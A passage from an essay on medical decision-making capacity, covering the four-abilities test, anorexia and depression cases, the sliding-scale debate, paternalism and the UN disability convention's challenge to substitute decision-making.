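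Capacity is also specific to a decision and a time. A patient may be able to choose between two painkillers but not between two courses of chemotherapy. The Tennessee judges compared this to the way a blind person can learn the shape of a small object by handling it but can't observe the shape of a cloud. A patient may also manage a hard choice in the morning and be too drowsy for it after a dose of medication, so doctors should assess patients when they are at their best.

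For the same reason, experts no longer accept general tests of mental function as tests of capacity. In the best known, the Mini-Mental State Examination, patients do tasks such as saying where they are and counting down from 100 in sevens. Appelbaum still finds it useful at the extremes, since patients who score below 19 out of 30 are very likely to lack capacity. Scores in between are a poor guide to whether someone can make a particular choice.

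The abilities come in degrees, but the verdict is yes or no, because someone has to have the final say about the operation. Assessors therefore need a threshold, and many raise it when the patient's choice is riskier, which is controversial.

Unusual values do not count against a patient. This assumption, called value neutrality, protects the Jehovah's Witness who refuses a blood transfusion and the dialysis patient who would rather die than continue treatment. Clinicians usually apply it by examining how the patient reached the decision and ignoring what the decision was. They accept a choice if it fits the patient's own beliefs and priorities.

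Charles Culver and Bernard Gert disagreed. They discussed a severely depressed patient who refused electroconvulsive therapy out of terror, although it had helped before and nothing else was working. Although the refusal fitted what the patient cared about most at that moment, they thought it irrational because most reasonable people would judge it so. Their critics reply that reasonable people disagree about how much suffering justifies refusing treatment. If the majority's answer became part of the test, the dialysis patient could lose the right to stop treatment.

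The last assumption is that a diagnosis cannot settle whether someone has capacity. Doctors used to treat people with mental illness as unable to decide anything, but many of them can make decisions. Fogal and Schwan's *Ditching Decision-Making Capacity* cites a meta-analysis that found incapacity in 68% of patients with learning disabilities, 44% of nursing home residents and 20% of people with mild cognitive impairment, compared with 2.8% of healthy older adults. Appelbaum estimates that about half of people in hospital with acute schizophrenia have an impairment in at least one ability, compared with 20% to 25% of those admitted with depression. Patients with active symptoms of bipolar disorder may be impaired about as often as those with schizophrenia.

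A diagnosis can make incapacity more or less likely, but assessors may not infer incapacity from the diagnosis alone. Severe dementia comes closest to an exception, since Appelbaum reports that everyone who has it lacks the capacity to consent to treatment. Illness also matters as a cause. Assessors accept disbelief in medical advice when it comes from Christian Science but not when it comes from a delusion, and the Mental Capacity Act requires that an impairment of the mind or brain cause the person's inability to decide.

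### Patients who pass and still seem unable to decide

Jacinta Tan, Tony Hope, Anne Stewart and colleagues interviewed ten young women with anorexia nervosa about their illness and treatment, and gave them the MacCAT-T. The women scored about as high as healthy people on understanding and reasoning. Most also intended to keep losing weight. They said being thin mattered more to them than family, friends, education or life itself. One explained that she hadn't really wanted to die: "it's just I wanted to lose weight, that was the main thing."

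According to *Affect, Values and Problems Assessing Decision-Making Capacity* (Hawkins, 2023), two of the ten patients clearly lacked appreciation. The others mostly seemed to know that they were ill. Ten patients are too few to show how common such awareness is, and the existing test can identify the problem in the many people with anorexia who deny that they are in danger. But the study shows that a person can pass the test while starving to death for the sake of a value that looks like a symptom.

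Depression raises a similar difficulty. Most of the depressed patients in the MacArthur study had no impaired scores. *Competence of Depressed Patients for Consent to Research* (1999), by Appelbaum, Grisso and colleagues, found few impairments among depressed outpatients, and those with worse symptoms did no worse. But both studies measured capacity with tools built on the four-abilities model, so if depression damages something the model leaves out, the tools will miss it.

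Critics suggest that checking whether patients grasp the facts can miss how mood affects the weight they give them. A severely depressed patient may understand and accept that a treatment could kill them, but not mind, and so give the risk less weight than they would when well. Bursztajn, Harding and colleagues (1991) reported in *Beyond Cognition* that, in their own practice, patients with major mood disorders can understand a medicine's risks and benefits yet fail to appreciate the benefits. Gutheil and Bursztajn (1986) had warned in *Clinicians' Guidelines for Assessing and Presenting Subtle Forms of Patient Incompetence* that incapacity in depression, mania and anorexia can be subtle enough to deceive clinicians and courts.

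The problem can arise without a psychiatric disorder. Hawkins adapts a case from the psychiatrist Jodi Halpern about a woman she calls Donna, an artist in her fifties who has diabetes and many close friends. Donna has already lost one leg, was depressed for a time, and recovered. She is calm when she comes into hospital to have the other leg amputated. Just after the operation, she refuses antibiotics and says that if she gets an infection, she wants to die of it. Her husband has told her that he is leaving her. A psychiatrist finds that she has all four abilities, and she dies of an infection within days.

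According to Halpern, extreme emotion has given such a person a false picture of the future that no evidence can change while the emotion lasts. Hawkins thinks this usually won't count as a failure of appreciation, because Donna accepts every medical fact and the main change is in what she wants.

Addiction may also undermine a choice that the person understands. Someone addicted to heroin who is offered a place in a trial that supplies the drug may fully understand the explanation and give sensible reasons for joining. The philosopher Louis Charland argued that such a choice may still mean little if the addiction almost guarantees it. Informed consent has to be voluntary, but the law mostly covers pressure from other people, such as threats, and barely addresses pressure from inside the person. Addressing it would require separating compulsion from ordinary strong desire, and no one has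 a reliable way to do that.

### Adding emotion, values or authenticity

Several critics would have assessors consider the patient's emotions as well as the four abilities. But people need emotions to choose, because without them they would not care about anything. Fear of an operation can also be a sensible response to a dangerous operation. An assessor would need to separate helpful emotions from harmful ones, and people tend to blame emotion when they dislike the decision. Assessors would then be back to judging patients by what they decide. A test of emotional response could also fail autistic people who respond unusually but decide well.

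Tan and colleagues instead suggested that the wish to be thin at any cost is a "pathological value", because anorexia produces it, whereas a Jehovah's Witness's values don't come from a disorder. Critics have pointed out that a value could come from an illness without damaging the person's ability to decide, so its origin alone doesn't show that the person lacks capacity. If anorexia produces the value and the value removes capacity, then the diagnosis would also be enough to show that someone lacks the capacity to refuse treatment. The argument is circular too, because psychiatrists define anorexia partly by the intense desire to be thin, so saying that the disorder causes the desire explains very little.

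Hope, Tan and colleagues later offered a subtler description. A person with anorexia may feel fat while knowing that they are dangerously thin, much as a stick in water looks bent to someone who knows it is straight. That feeling may lead them to refuse food even though they don't believe it. When a doctor asks for a reason, the only logical one they can give is "I would rather risk death than gain weight". The patient may have constructed this preference during the conversation to satisfy the doctor.

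If that is right, an interviewer can turn a patient's confused state of mind into a tidy argument and then credit the patient with it. This seems to be the most damaging criticism of the interview method, since value neutrality depends on taking patients' stated preferences at face value. But the criticism doesn't give assessors a way to tell which preferences are genuine.

Authenticity is another possible addition. The psychiatrist Scott Kim proposes asking whether the values behind a decision are the patient's own and, if they seem not to be, whether they appeared with the onset of an illness. This works best for someone whose outlook has changed suddenly, such as a patient who stopped taking antidepressants three weeks ago and now wants to die. It works less well for anorexia, which often begins before a person has settled adult values to compare with. Many young women with the disorder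 also regard it as part of who they are, so an assessor would have to overrule them about their own identity. People also sometimes learn from being ill. For example, a patient who refuses a second round of a gruelling treatment may have changed their mind because of the first. Kim is aware of these dangers and recommends great caution, so patients in many of the troubling cases would still be judged able to decide.

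Hawkins argues that capacity is the ability to look after one's own interests at least as well as most people can. She would keep the four abilities and add an exception. A patient who has all four should still count as lacking capacity if there is good evidence that they are making a serious mistake about their own welfare and they also have a condition known to make such mistakes more likely. She judges welfare by the patient's own standards, looking at happiness, suffering and involvement with the people and projects that matter to them.

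Donna would meet both conditions. So would Terence, Hawkins's example of a young man with anorexia who refuses to be fed two years after his diagnosis, when his chance of full recovery is still high. Someone who has had anorexia for decades, with a poor quality of life and little prospect of recovery, might not meet both, because it would be unclear whether refusing treatment was a mistake.

This proposal uses both of the things that capacity assessment is supposed to avoid. Hawkins agrees that neither condition would be acceptable alone, but argues that the combination is. Requiring both does prevent the crudest abuses, since a doctor could not overrule a patient just for having anorexia or just for choosing to die. But it places a heavy burden on assessors, who would have to predict how a particular person's life would go and how that person would feel about it. Hawkins would require several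 specially trained people to agree on this judgment, and she does not recommend adopting the test before further research.

### People who fail and still know what they want

Other revisions address the opposite worry, that the standard test leads people to ignore wishes that deserve to be followed. The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska argued that many people in the middle stages of Alzheimer's disease still have values, even though they are too confused and forgetful to make medical decisions. She thinks others should help them pursue what they care about now rather than simply follow instructions they wrote years earlier. People who lose capacity no longer have the final say, but their wishes still matter to whoever decides for them.

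*Three Kinds of Decision-Making Capacity for Refusing Medical Interventions* (Mark Navin, Abram Brummett and Jason Wasserman, 2022) went further and argued that some of these patients should keep the final say when they refuse treatment. It called the standard version comparative capacity, because it requires a patient to weigh the available options against each other, and added two less demanding kinds. A patient has burdens-based capacity if they have an overriding objection to some burden that every treatment would impose. A patient has goals-based capacity if treatment conflicts with a goal that matters more to them than anything else. For example, a man with dementia may be unable to compare two cancer drugs but know that he refuses to spend his last months in hospital. If both drugs would keep him there, he has a reason to refuse them without comparing them.

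This would help patients with firm and simple wishes. It would not resolve the case of Terence, whose refusal to gain weight overrides almost everything else. An assessor would still need a way to tell a settled commitment from a symptom.

Fogal and Schwan sympathise with the proposal but think it only modestly extends Appelbaum's framework. Each of the three kinds is still a yes-or-no verdict about the same four abilities, and the kinds differ only in how much and what sort of each ability a patient needs. Fogal and Schwan would drop the concept of capacity from clinical ethics altogether, because they think it hides the ethical reasons for or against letting a patient decide. They want to replace it with a different measure of the patient's autonomy, meaning the power to act on one's own beliefs and values, and a different way of settling who has the final say.

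## Should the bar for capacity rise with the stakes?

Many assessors require a person to show more decision-making ability when the choice is more dangerous, a practice that ethicists call the sliding scale. On this view, a woman with mild dementia might be able to accept an antibiotic for a urinary infection, because the drug is safe and should keep her out of hospital. She might still be unable to decide about brain surgery that could lengthen her life but lower its quality.

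Schöne-Seifert (2017), in *Patients' Decision-Making Competence*, took this example from an article that teaches doctors about capacity. She noticed that it leaves unclear whether the woman lacks the capacity to decide about surgery because it is dangerous or because it is complicated, and whether the woman could refuse the antibiotic as well as accept it. Much of the dispute about the sliding scale is over these two questions.

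### Drane's three standards

In 1985 the ethicist James Drane proposed three standards of capacity. The lowest applies to patients who accept a safe treatment with a large benefit. They need only be conscious and able to express consent, even implicitly. The middle standard applies when a dangerous treatment offers the only chance of recovery. Patients must understand their condition and the treatment, but they need not be able to weigh the options critically against their own beliefs and values. The highest applies to patients who refuse a safe treatment with a large benefit. They must be reflective and self-critical, and have what Drane called "mature coping devices".

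Drane argued briefly that doctors already worked this way, and that they had to balance respect for a patient's choice against the patient's good. The philosophers Buchanan and Brock defended the idea at length in *Deciding for Others* (1986) and in a 1989 book with the same title. They argued that a test of capacity serves two values, the patient's well-being and the patient's right to decide, and that it can go wrong in two ways. A doctor may honour a choice that the patient was not able to make, and the patient may suffer for it. Or a doctor may take a choice away from someone who was able to make it. A higher bar leads to fewer mistakes of the first kind and more of the second. They therefore saw where to set the bar as a value judgment that should depend on how much harm the choice could do.

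If doctors used a single bar for every decision and set it high enough for brain surgery, many people with mild dementia could not accept an antibiotic. A bar low enough for the antibiotic would let badly confused patients refuse treatment that would save their lives. Stanford University's *Capacity and the competent patient*, a set of course notes on the book, lists other reasons Buchanan and Brock gave for a moving bar, including that people judge competence this way in the rest of life and that a moving bar confines a finding of incapacity to a particular context.

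### Able to say yes but not no

Suppose the woman's infection spreads to her blood. Antibiotics will almost certainly cure her, and without them she will probably die. She has to meet only Drane's lowest standard to accept them, but his highest to refuse them. In the same state of mind, she could therefore have the capacity to consent to the antibiotics but not to refuse them.

Accepting can also require more capacity than refusing, as it would if doctors offered her a place in an early trial of a risky drug. Refusals face the higher bar more often because doctors mostly recommend treatments they expect to help. Buchanan and Brock also thought that doctors' greater knowledge made it reasonable to ask more of patients who reject their advice.

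Doctors tend to assess only the patients who refuse, but this doesn't commit them to the asymmetry. Someone who accepts good advice gives them no reason to doubt the usual presumption of capacity. As den Hartogh argued in *Do we need a threshold conception of competence?* (2015), testing everybody would be far more intrusive. But he thought the result of a test has to apply both ways. If doctors find that a patient who refuses cannot make the decision, her consent would not have been valid either, so they still need a representative's agreement if she changes her mind and accepts.

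Mary Northern, the Tennessee woman with gangrenous feet, thought her feet were only dirty. If she had agreed to the amputation, probably nobody would have questioned her capacity, even though that belief gave her no better grounds for agreeing than for refusing. The court ordered the amputation, but it never took place, and she died in hospital, according to the Stanford University notes.

### Putting numbers on the bar

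Some arithmetic makes the case for a moving bar clearer. Let p be the probability that a patient's choice is sound, meaning that she had enough ability to make it, whether or not it is wise. Let H be the harm of honouring an unsound choice, and W the wrong of overriding a sound one. If doctors honour the choice, the expected cost is (1 − p)H. If they override it, the expected cost is pW. Honouring the choice costs less when (1 − p)H is smaller than pW, which works out as:

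p > H / (H + W)

The table applies this to the woman with the infection, with invented values for H and W.

| Her choice | Harm compared with wrong | Bar for p |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the antibiotics | H is a ninth of W | 0.1 |
| Pick one of two similar painkillers | H equals W | 0.5 |
| Refuse the antibiotics | H is nine times W | 0.9 |

If doctors think there is an 80% chance that she can make these choices, they should let her accept the antibiotics and choose a painkiller, but not refuse the antibiotics.

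This is only an illustration, because nobody can measure p to a decimal place or put a death and an affront to someone's freedom on one scale. Also, H is harm to the patient, whereas most of the harm from a misleading thumbs-up would fall on other users. The numbers still help, because defenders of the sliding scale are often vague. In *Should Assessments of Decision-Making Capacity Be Risk-Sensitive?*, Berens and Kim (2022) reviewed 41 works on the subject and found that those appealing to a balance between autonomy and welfare generally don't explain the balancing in detail.

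In the formula, the bar depends on the ratio of H to W, and a graver decision usually raises both. Forcing a blood transfusion on a Jehovah's Witness, for example, is a far greater wrong than giving someone the other painkiller. If H and W both grow tenfold, the bar stays where it was. So the case for a higher bar also needs the claim, which Drane and others make, that as the danger increases, the harm of honouring an unsound choice grows faster than the wrong of overriding a sound one. That is plausible for a frightened patient who would be grateful afterwards, but less so for someone acting on a lifelong conviction.

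A moving bar can also lead doctors to overrule many patients who are able to decide. Suppose that 100 patients refuse the antibiotics, and that 80 of them are able to decide but doctors can't tell which. Honouring every refusal means honouring 20 unsound ones, for a total harm of 20H, or 180W. Overriding every refusal wrongs 80 capable patients, for a total of 80W. Under the formula, doctors should therefore override them all, which means overruling four capable people for each one they protect.

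Buchanan and Brock knew that any policy of setting a stricter standard for riskier choices would override some capable people, and they accepted this. The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg had also wanted a stricter standard, but he hoped to avoid paternalism, meaning interference with people for their own good. Buchanan and Brock replied that only someone who ranks preventing harm above respecting autonomy can accept overriding capable people. Schöne-Seifert thinks their reply was too quick, because someone who puts autonomy first could accept a few mistaken overrides if these saved many people from harm they had never really chosen. But her argument depends on the proportions, and it would fail if four capable people were overruled for each person protected.

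### Ability does not change with danger

An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows why many people find the sliding scale odd. A cooking student who makes a perfect omelette nine times out of ten has the same skill whether a failure means scrambled eggs for breakfast or losing a place at chef school. The school may want someone who fails less often, but that doesn't make this student a worse cook. Likewise, the woman with the infection doesn't become less able to think when she refuses.

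The philosopher Ian Wilks answered with the example of a tightrope walker who sometimes falls. He thought it natural to call this person competent to walk with a safety net but not without one, although their skill is the same either way. Douglas reports in *A Pragmatic Argument for an Acceptance-Refusal Asymmetry in Competence Requirements* (2022) that Neil Pickering, Giles Newton-Howes and Simon Walker suspect the example confuses competence with safety. Schöne-Seifert adds that it tests the wrong skill, because patients decide whether to have an operation rather than perform it. The better comparison is with the walker's ability to decide whether to go without a net. To decide that well, walkers must judge their own balance honestly and understand what a fall would do, and a clumsy walker might be able to do both.

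*Difficult Capacity Cases*, an interview study with psychiatrists, describes a hospital case that illustrates the objection. An assessor found that a woman with anorexia and difficulty swallowing lacked the capacity to decide what to eat. A speech and language therapist then clarified that certain foods were less likely to choke her than staff had thought, and a psychiatrist found that she had capacity. Other support may have helped her in the meantime, but the therapist's information was about the risk of choking rather than her ability to make decisions.

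Critics also worry about who sets the bar. Mark Wicclair warned that doctors who find a choice too dangerous could demand a level of understanding or reasoning that nobody can reach. The principle against overruling capable patients would then protect no one, because any patient doctors wanted to overrule would count as incapable. Charles Culver and Bernard Gert held that the point of finding someone competent to decide about a treatment is to let them make whichever decision they want. They treated the rationality of a particular decision as a separate question.

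The scale may appeal partly because people confuse danger with difficulty, as Wicclair and others have suggested. Brain surgery is both dangerous and hard to understand, and a harder decision does take more ability. But refusing a life-saving antibiotic is a grave but fairly simple decision, while comparing five similar blood pressure tablets could be difficult even though the choice hardly matters. Difficulty also can't explain the asymmetry, since a patient has to consider the same facts whether she says yes or no.

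Schöne-Seifert also objects to the lowest standard on Drane's scale. A severely demented man who nods at a pill meets it, so his nod counts as consent, but if he shook his head, the doctors would overrule him. She calls this autonomy illusory and thinks it hides who is making the decision. In her view, staff should still follow such a patient's harmless wishes wherever they can, but someone with proper authority should consent to the treatment.

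### Defending a bar that moves

The main reply is that tests of capacity have always been partly about protection. If society cared only about free choice, doctors would honour any choice a patient could express, without assessing capacity. They assess it because confused people can come to harm. Any threshold therefore balances freedom against protection, and it makes sense to set it differently when one choice is much more dangerous than the other.

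I think this answers the cook example, because we can say that nine good omelettes in ten is enough for breakfast but not for the school without claiming that the omelettes get worse. It answers Wicclair less well, because it doesn't limit how far doctors may raise the bar. Schöne-Seifert would avoid the problem by setting one threshold for every treatment, at the abilities of an ordinary adult.

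The bar can also vary with the stakes while staying the same for accepting and refusing a treatment. In the version den Hartogh thinks coherent, it depends on the most dangerous option on offer, not the one the patient prefers. A patient might be free to choose among three painkillers, but not if a fourth that could stop her heart were added. This removes the oddest feature of Drane's scheme, but it also means that if the woman with the infection can't validly refuse the antibiotics, she can't validly accept them either. Doctors would then need someone else's consent to give her a drug she is asking for.

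Bromwich and Millum (2026) offer an alternative in *The Separate Grounds of Competence*. They argue that competence consists of two rights that depend on different abilities. One is the power to give permission, which requires only the ability to value things. The other is a claim against paternalistic interference in one's decisions, which requires the ability to be responsible for those decisions.

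Their example is Medhi, who has moderate dementia, takes pride in helping others and has given blood for years. He can't remember the difference between donating blood and donating plasma for long enough to compare them, so they think he would fail the four-abilities test. Yet it seems absurd that someone else should have to authorise his blood donation. On their account, his consent counts, but his carers may step in if he volunteers for a risky cancer trial, convinced that the drug will cure him, and can no longer be responsible for such a decision. For the woman with the infection, this presumably means that her consent gives real permission but her refusal may not be final, without any change to the bar for capacity.

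### More evidence instead of more ability

Many critics of the sliding scale would keep the required ability fixed but ask doctors to be surer that the patient has it when the danger is greater. Of the works that Berens and Kim reviewed, 22 supported requiring more ability as the risk rises, 12 supported requiring only more evidence, and 7 supported neither. The critics always objected to requiring more ability and never to requiring more evidence.

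Suppose doctors could score a patient's ability to make decisions out of 10, and a treatment decision requires a 6. After three long interviews, they are certain that one patient scores 7. If a life-threatening refusal required an 8, they would overrule her, but if it only required more evidence that she scores at least 6, they would have to let her refuse. Another patient seems to score about 7 after a short conversation at night, though her true score could be anywhere from 5 to 9. That evidence is enough to let her choose a painkiller, but before letting her refuse antibiotics that would save her life, the doctors should treat her fever and talk to her again in the morning.

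The formula fits this version better than it fits Drane's, because p measures how certain the doctors are that a patient has enough ability. Once they are certain, p is 1, and they should honour her choice however large H is.

Douglas separates the true standard of competence, the ability a person needs to decide autonomously, from the test doctors use to judge whether someone meets it. Even if the true standard is the same for every choice, the test can be stricter for refusals, because doctors normally offer only treatments they expect to help. Wrongly respecting an incapable patient's refusal will probably deprive her of the treatment that was best for her, whereas if she consents, she will probably get it anyway. *Justifying risk-related standards of capacity via autonomy alone* (2021) also treats the rising standard as a matter of evidence, and derives it from the presumption of capacity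 and a "reasonable person" standard.

More interviews with the patient won't remove all the doctors' uncertainty because, as Douglas points out, they are also unsure how much ability autonomy requires, which philosophers dispute. Wilks questions whether requiring more evidence of ability differs in practice from requiring more ability. It may not in an emergency, when doctors have to act on what they know. If the patient with the uncertain score will die before morning, they may overrule her under either requirement.

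### What courts and hospitals do

English judges have described the higher bar as a need for greater ability. In Re T, the court held, "The more serious the decision, the greater the capacity required." Douglas notes that something close to the asymmetry between consent and refusal has also played an important role in court judgments, and cites two cases about minors, Re R and Re W. The literature review *Assisted dying requests from people in detention* found some consistency across legal frameworks in setting higher legal and medical preconditions for more severe interventions with longer-lasting consequences.

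Berens and Kim write that clinicians widely accept the sliding scale too. Its supporters include Grisso and Appelbaum, whose MacCAT-T interview lets each assessor raise or lower the bar for capacity. Several of the psychiatrists in *Difficult Capacity Cases* described doing so.

The Mental Capacity Act in England and Wales fits less easily with either version. It sets the same more-likely-than-not standard for every decision, however grave, which is a fixed bar of 0.5 in the formula. Doctors would break this rule if they overrode a refusal because they were only 80% sure the patient had capacity, but they can investigate more thoroughly when more is at stake.

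*Mental capacity assessment in the multi-professional real world* found that some people who assess capacity under the Act felt that starting an assessment might itself be paternalistic. Others thought it right to query capacity when a decision was very risky. New draft official guidance distinguishes "considering" someone's capacity from "assessing" it, so that staff can raise a doubt without abandoning the presumption of capacity.

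Requiring more evidence withstands the objections best, as long as it means a more careful assessment. Patients need the same ability to accept treatment as to refuse it, those who clearly have it may choose either, and the extra work falls on the doctors. The risk is that doctors will never be satisfied. If H is 99 times W, the formula puts the bar at 0.99, and it is hard to imagine an interview making anyone that sure. A doctor who dislikes a refusal could keep asking for another opinion until the patient gives in. A fixed legal standard such as the Act's guards against this, but it also means honouring some refusals by patients who lacked capacity.

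A doctor is sometimes convinced that a patient has capacity but still wants to stop her because her choice is so harmful. Den Hartogh thinks that harm can count against a patient's authority to decide, but that doctors should weigh it openly, alongside her abilities, her values and the infringement of her autonomy, instead of declaring her incapable.

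## When is it paternalism to set aside a person's judgment?

A doctor who stops a capable patient from making a harmful choice, purely for the patient's good, is acting paternalistically. If the patient lacks capacity, the doctor can argue that the patient was not really able to choose. Capacity tests depend heavily on this argument. In 2014 a United Nations committee rejected it and told governments to stop using the tests to take decisions away from people.

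The philosopher Gerald Dworkin, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, defines paternalism as interfering with someone's liberty or autonomy, without their consent, only because one believes this will make them better off or promote their interests or values. Lying to someone can count as interference, even if no force is involved. Interference can be paternalistic even when the person doesn't object, because someone who is unaware of it has not consented to it.

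Whether an act is paternalistic depends partly on its motive. A doctor who isolates an infectious patient to protect the rest of the ward is not acting paternalistically, even if isolation also helps the patient. Similarly, a developer that leaves out a manic user's rating solely to protect other users is not being paternalistic towards the manic user, though it may be treating them unfairly. If the developer also wants to protect that user from an assistant that worsens their mania, its motives are mixed, which Dworkin regards as a difficulty for his definition.

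### The man on the bridge

The standard test case comes from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). A man is about to cross an unsafe bridge, and there is no time to warn him. Mill thought anyone could seize him and turn him back without really infringing his liberty, because "he does not desire to fall into the river". If the bridge were only risky, Mill thought people should warn the man and let him decide. He made an exception for children and anyone who is delirious or too excited or absorbed to reflect properly. The sleepless user with the business plan might fit that description.

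Joel Feinberg used the case to separate soft from hard paternalism. A soft paternalist would hold the man back only until it was clear that he knew the bridge was unsafe and was choosing freely. If he still wanted to cross, even to die, the soft paternalist would let him go, while a hard paternalist would sometimes keep holding him.

Arneson explains in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* that, for Feinberg, a fully voluntary choice is free of coercion, factual mistakes and faulty reasoning, and the person makes it carefully and in a fit emotional state. Feinberg required only that a choice be voluntary enough, and he set a higher standard when the harm would be greater or harder to undo. He also doubted that protecting people from their nonvoluntary choices, known as soft paternalism, was really paternalism. He described such choices as "the genuine choices of no one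 at all", so protecting people from them was like protecting them from a stranger.

Arneson thinks this goes too far. People can voluntarily act against their settled values, and a man who has always made big decisions in a hurry is acting in character when he makes another. Arneson also rejects Feinberg's absolute ban on criminal laws that protect people from their own voluntary choices. Requiring seat belts restricts drivers far less than making them live by a state religion, and it can prevent enormous harm. Feinberg answered that a person's life "belongs to him and to no one else".

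Gerald Dworkin's distinction between "weak" and "strong" paternalism also matters for mental illness. Suppose a man tries to jump out of a window because he believes he will float to the ground. A weak paternalist would restrain him, since he is mistaken about a fact and the jump would defeat his own aims. If he jumps because he thinks it important to be spontaneous, only a strong paternalist would stop him, because the disagreement is about values.

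In theory, setting aside a person's judgment is easier to justify when the person is deluded than when they are manic. A man who refuses food because he believes it is poisoned wants to stay alive, and refusing it works against that aim. A manic user who decides to start a business might know that most new businesses fail and not care. Setting that choice aside would be strong paternalism unless someone could show that the user's mood had made it insufficiently voluntary.

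### When a finding of incapacity hides disapproval

Den Hartogh calls paternalism hard when others judge the person competent and soft when they do not. The result of a capacity test therefore determines which kind a doctor is practising. The tests have moral appeal because soft paternalism is widely, though not universally, accepted as a reason for limiting liberty, according to *Tensions between policy and practice*.

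Auckland calls the law's approach a "cliff-edge" because a patient found to fall just short of capacity loses the final say altogether.

A doctor who dislikes a patient's choice may therefore be tempted to judge the patient incapable. *How to reveal disguised paternalism* points out that such a finding can make hard paternalism look soft. *Value-impregnated factual claims may undermine medical decision-making* describes a survey by Hermann and colleagues in which physicians considered patients who refused life-saving chemotherapy and wanted assisted suicide. About 26% said that their own values influenced their judgment of such a patient's capacity "rather much" or "very much", and another 52% said "rather little". About 16% wanted to be personally convinced that assisted suicide was the best option before counting the patient as competent.

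Doctors' values may matter less in ordinary cases than in assisted suicide, which is unusually controversial, but there is similar evidence from everyday practice in England and Wales. In *Mental Capacity and the Right to Make Stupid Decisions*, Keeling discusses research that found a "concertina effect", in which staff assessed capacity and best interests at the same time. The researchers suspected that staff had often already decided what to do and then needed a finding of incapacity to do it. This reverses the order required for soft paternalism, in which the finding of incapacity comes before the decision to intervene. It also means the assessment isn't value-neutral, since staff are judging the decision rather than how the person reached it.

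### The disability-rights challenge

One response would be to train assessors better. Many disability-rights advocates instead want to stop using the test to decide who may choose, partly because people who lost that right have been abused. *An end to coercion* notes documented abuses under systems that let officials overrule patients, including sexual and physical abuse and the use of psychiatry to suppress political dissent.

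Their main legal instrument is the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which the General Assembly adopted in 2006. Article 12 requires states to recognise that people with disabilities have the same legal capacity as everyone else in every area of life, and to give them access to the support they may need to use it.

The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, the expert body that monitors the Convention, gave it a far-reaching interpretation in *General comment No. 1* (2014). The Committee distinguished mental capacity, meaning a person's decision-making skills, from legal capacity, meaning the ability to hold rights and to act on them in ways the law recognises. Signing a contract and refusing an operation both exercise legal capacity. The Committee accepted that decision-making skills vary, but held that everyone has full legal capacity whatever their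 skills.

The Committee objected to three bases for taking away legal capacity: a diagnosis (the "status approach"), the bad consequences of a decision (the "outcome approach"), and how well the person understands and weighs information (the "functional approach"). Most experts on capacity already reject the first two, so the dispute is over the functional approach, which includes the four-abilities model.

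The Committee objected that people apply functional tests to those with disabilities in a discriminatory way, and that the tests rely on the assumption that an assessor can accurately judge the inner workings of someone's mind. The first objection has some force against the Mental Capacity Act. Two people might weigh a decision equally badly, one because of dementia and the other out of habit, and only the person with dementia could lose the right to make it. The second objection is weaker. Assessors do make mistakes, but if nobody could ever act on a judgment about another person's mind, it would also be hard to protect people from manipulation, which the Committee wants states to do.

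The Committee called for supported decision-making to replace substitute decision-making. A person might choose trusted friends to help them decide, get support from people with similar experience, or use an unusual way of communicating. Suppose a man in a psychotic episode refuses a tablet because he thinks the nurse is poisoning him. Supporters could bring in someone he trusts, let him open a sealed packet, or ask whether he would accept a different treatment. If he still refused, the staff would have to respect his decision, because the Committee allows no exception for a crisis.

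When nobody can work out what a person wants, even after significant efforts, others should follow the "best interpretation of will and preferences" and not what they think is in the person's best interests. The Committee also wanted police officers and social workers to give complaints and statements from disabled people the same weight as anyone else's, and it ruled out denying anyone a vote because of their decision-making ability.

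### Would people be better off without substitute decisions?

Some critics argue that Article 12 allows capacity tests as long as they apply to everyone. In *Adverse consequences of article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights*, Scholten and Gather (2017) instead take the Committee's interpretation as given and argue that it would harm people with mental disabilities in six ways.

Scholten and Gather's first two objections concern well-being and autonomy. Someone in a severe psychotic episode may refuse a treatment they would have wanted when well. Respecting the refusal exposes them to risks they would not have accepted, and it can also stop them living by their own idea of a good life. Scholten and Gather understand autonomy as the ability to live by that idea over time, which is more than getting what one wants at a given moment.

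Two more objections concern the supporters. If a confused man's sister told the hospital what she thought he wanted, the law would treat the decision as his, even if it mostly reflected her own wishes. Staff would find it harder to notice or challenge her influence than if she were openly deciding for him. He would also be solely responsible for the result.

The remaining objections are about support and planning. Someone has to decide who needs help, and it is hard to see how to do this without considering how well people can decide for themselves. The Committee asked for new, non-discriminatory indicators of need but did not suggest any. Scholten and Gather also think the Committee's position would undermine advance directives, the documents in which people say how they want to be treated if they lose capacity.

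One proposal would combine support with a capacity test. Staff would first have to help the patient decide, much as the Mental Capacity Act already requires. Someone else could make the decision only if that failed, and that person would also get help to follow the patient's values. There is some evidence that the first step works, since fairly simple measures have improved decision-making in people with schizophrenia, bipolar disorder and mild dementia.

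The evidence on substitute decisions is mixed. Scholten and Gather cite a review in which substitutes correctly predicted patients' treatment preferences only about 68% of the time. They also cite a study in which 83% of patients whose preferences had been overruled while they lacked capacity later approved of the treatment. That is reassuring, but the study covered psychiatric patients who regained capacity, so it can't show what people who never recovered would have thought.

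Michael Bach and Lana Kerzner proposed a less radical version of supported decision-making in Canada. A person would keep legal capacity if someone who knew them could reasonably identify their will or intentions from their behavior and act accordingly. This would protect someone who can't explain a decision but whose family can see what they want. Scholten and Gather reply that doctors would still have to follow many treatment refusals made in a psychotic episode, because relatives can often tell what the person wants.

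The combined model seems the most defensible of these proposals. It keeps the Committee's emphasis on support and still lets someone step in when support fails. But assessors still give the verdict, so the model does nothing by itself about the doctors in Hermann's survey.

### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

The Committee maintained its position in 2025, when it recommended that North Korea abolish guardianship and "all forms of substituted decision-making" (International Disability Alliance, 2025).

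Many states have not gone that far. When they ratified the Convention, Australia, Canada, France, the Netherlands and Norway declared that they understood Article 12 to allow substitute decisions. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court held in 2016 that the Convention does not forbid taking a treatment decision away from someone who lacks capacity. England and Wales still use the Mental Capacity Act's test, and the recent draft guidance refines how staff apply it. According to e-Include's *Article 12 CRPD*, guardianship systems across Europe conflict with Article 12.

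UN bodies also disagree about coercive care, and Dainius Pūras, a UN human rights expert, called this an impasse. *Surveying the Geneva impasse* distinguishes four versions of the view that states should abolish coercive care. It also separates coercive care from care that merely lacks consent. This matters for people with advanced dementia, who may be unable to consent to being washed but may not resist it.

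### A plan made between episodes

Many people with fluctuating conditions have two sets of wishes and have to ask which should take priority. The argument so far has assumed that a person has only one set at a time.

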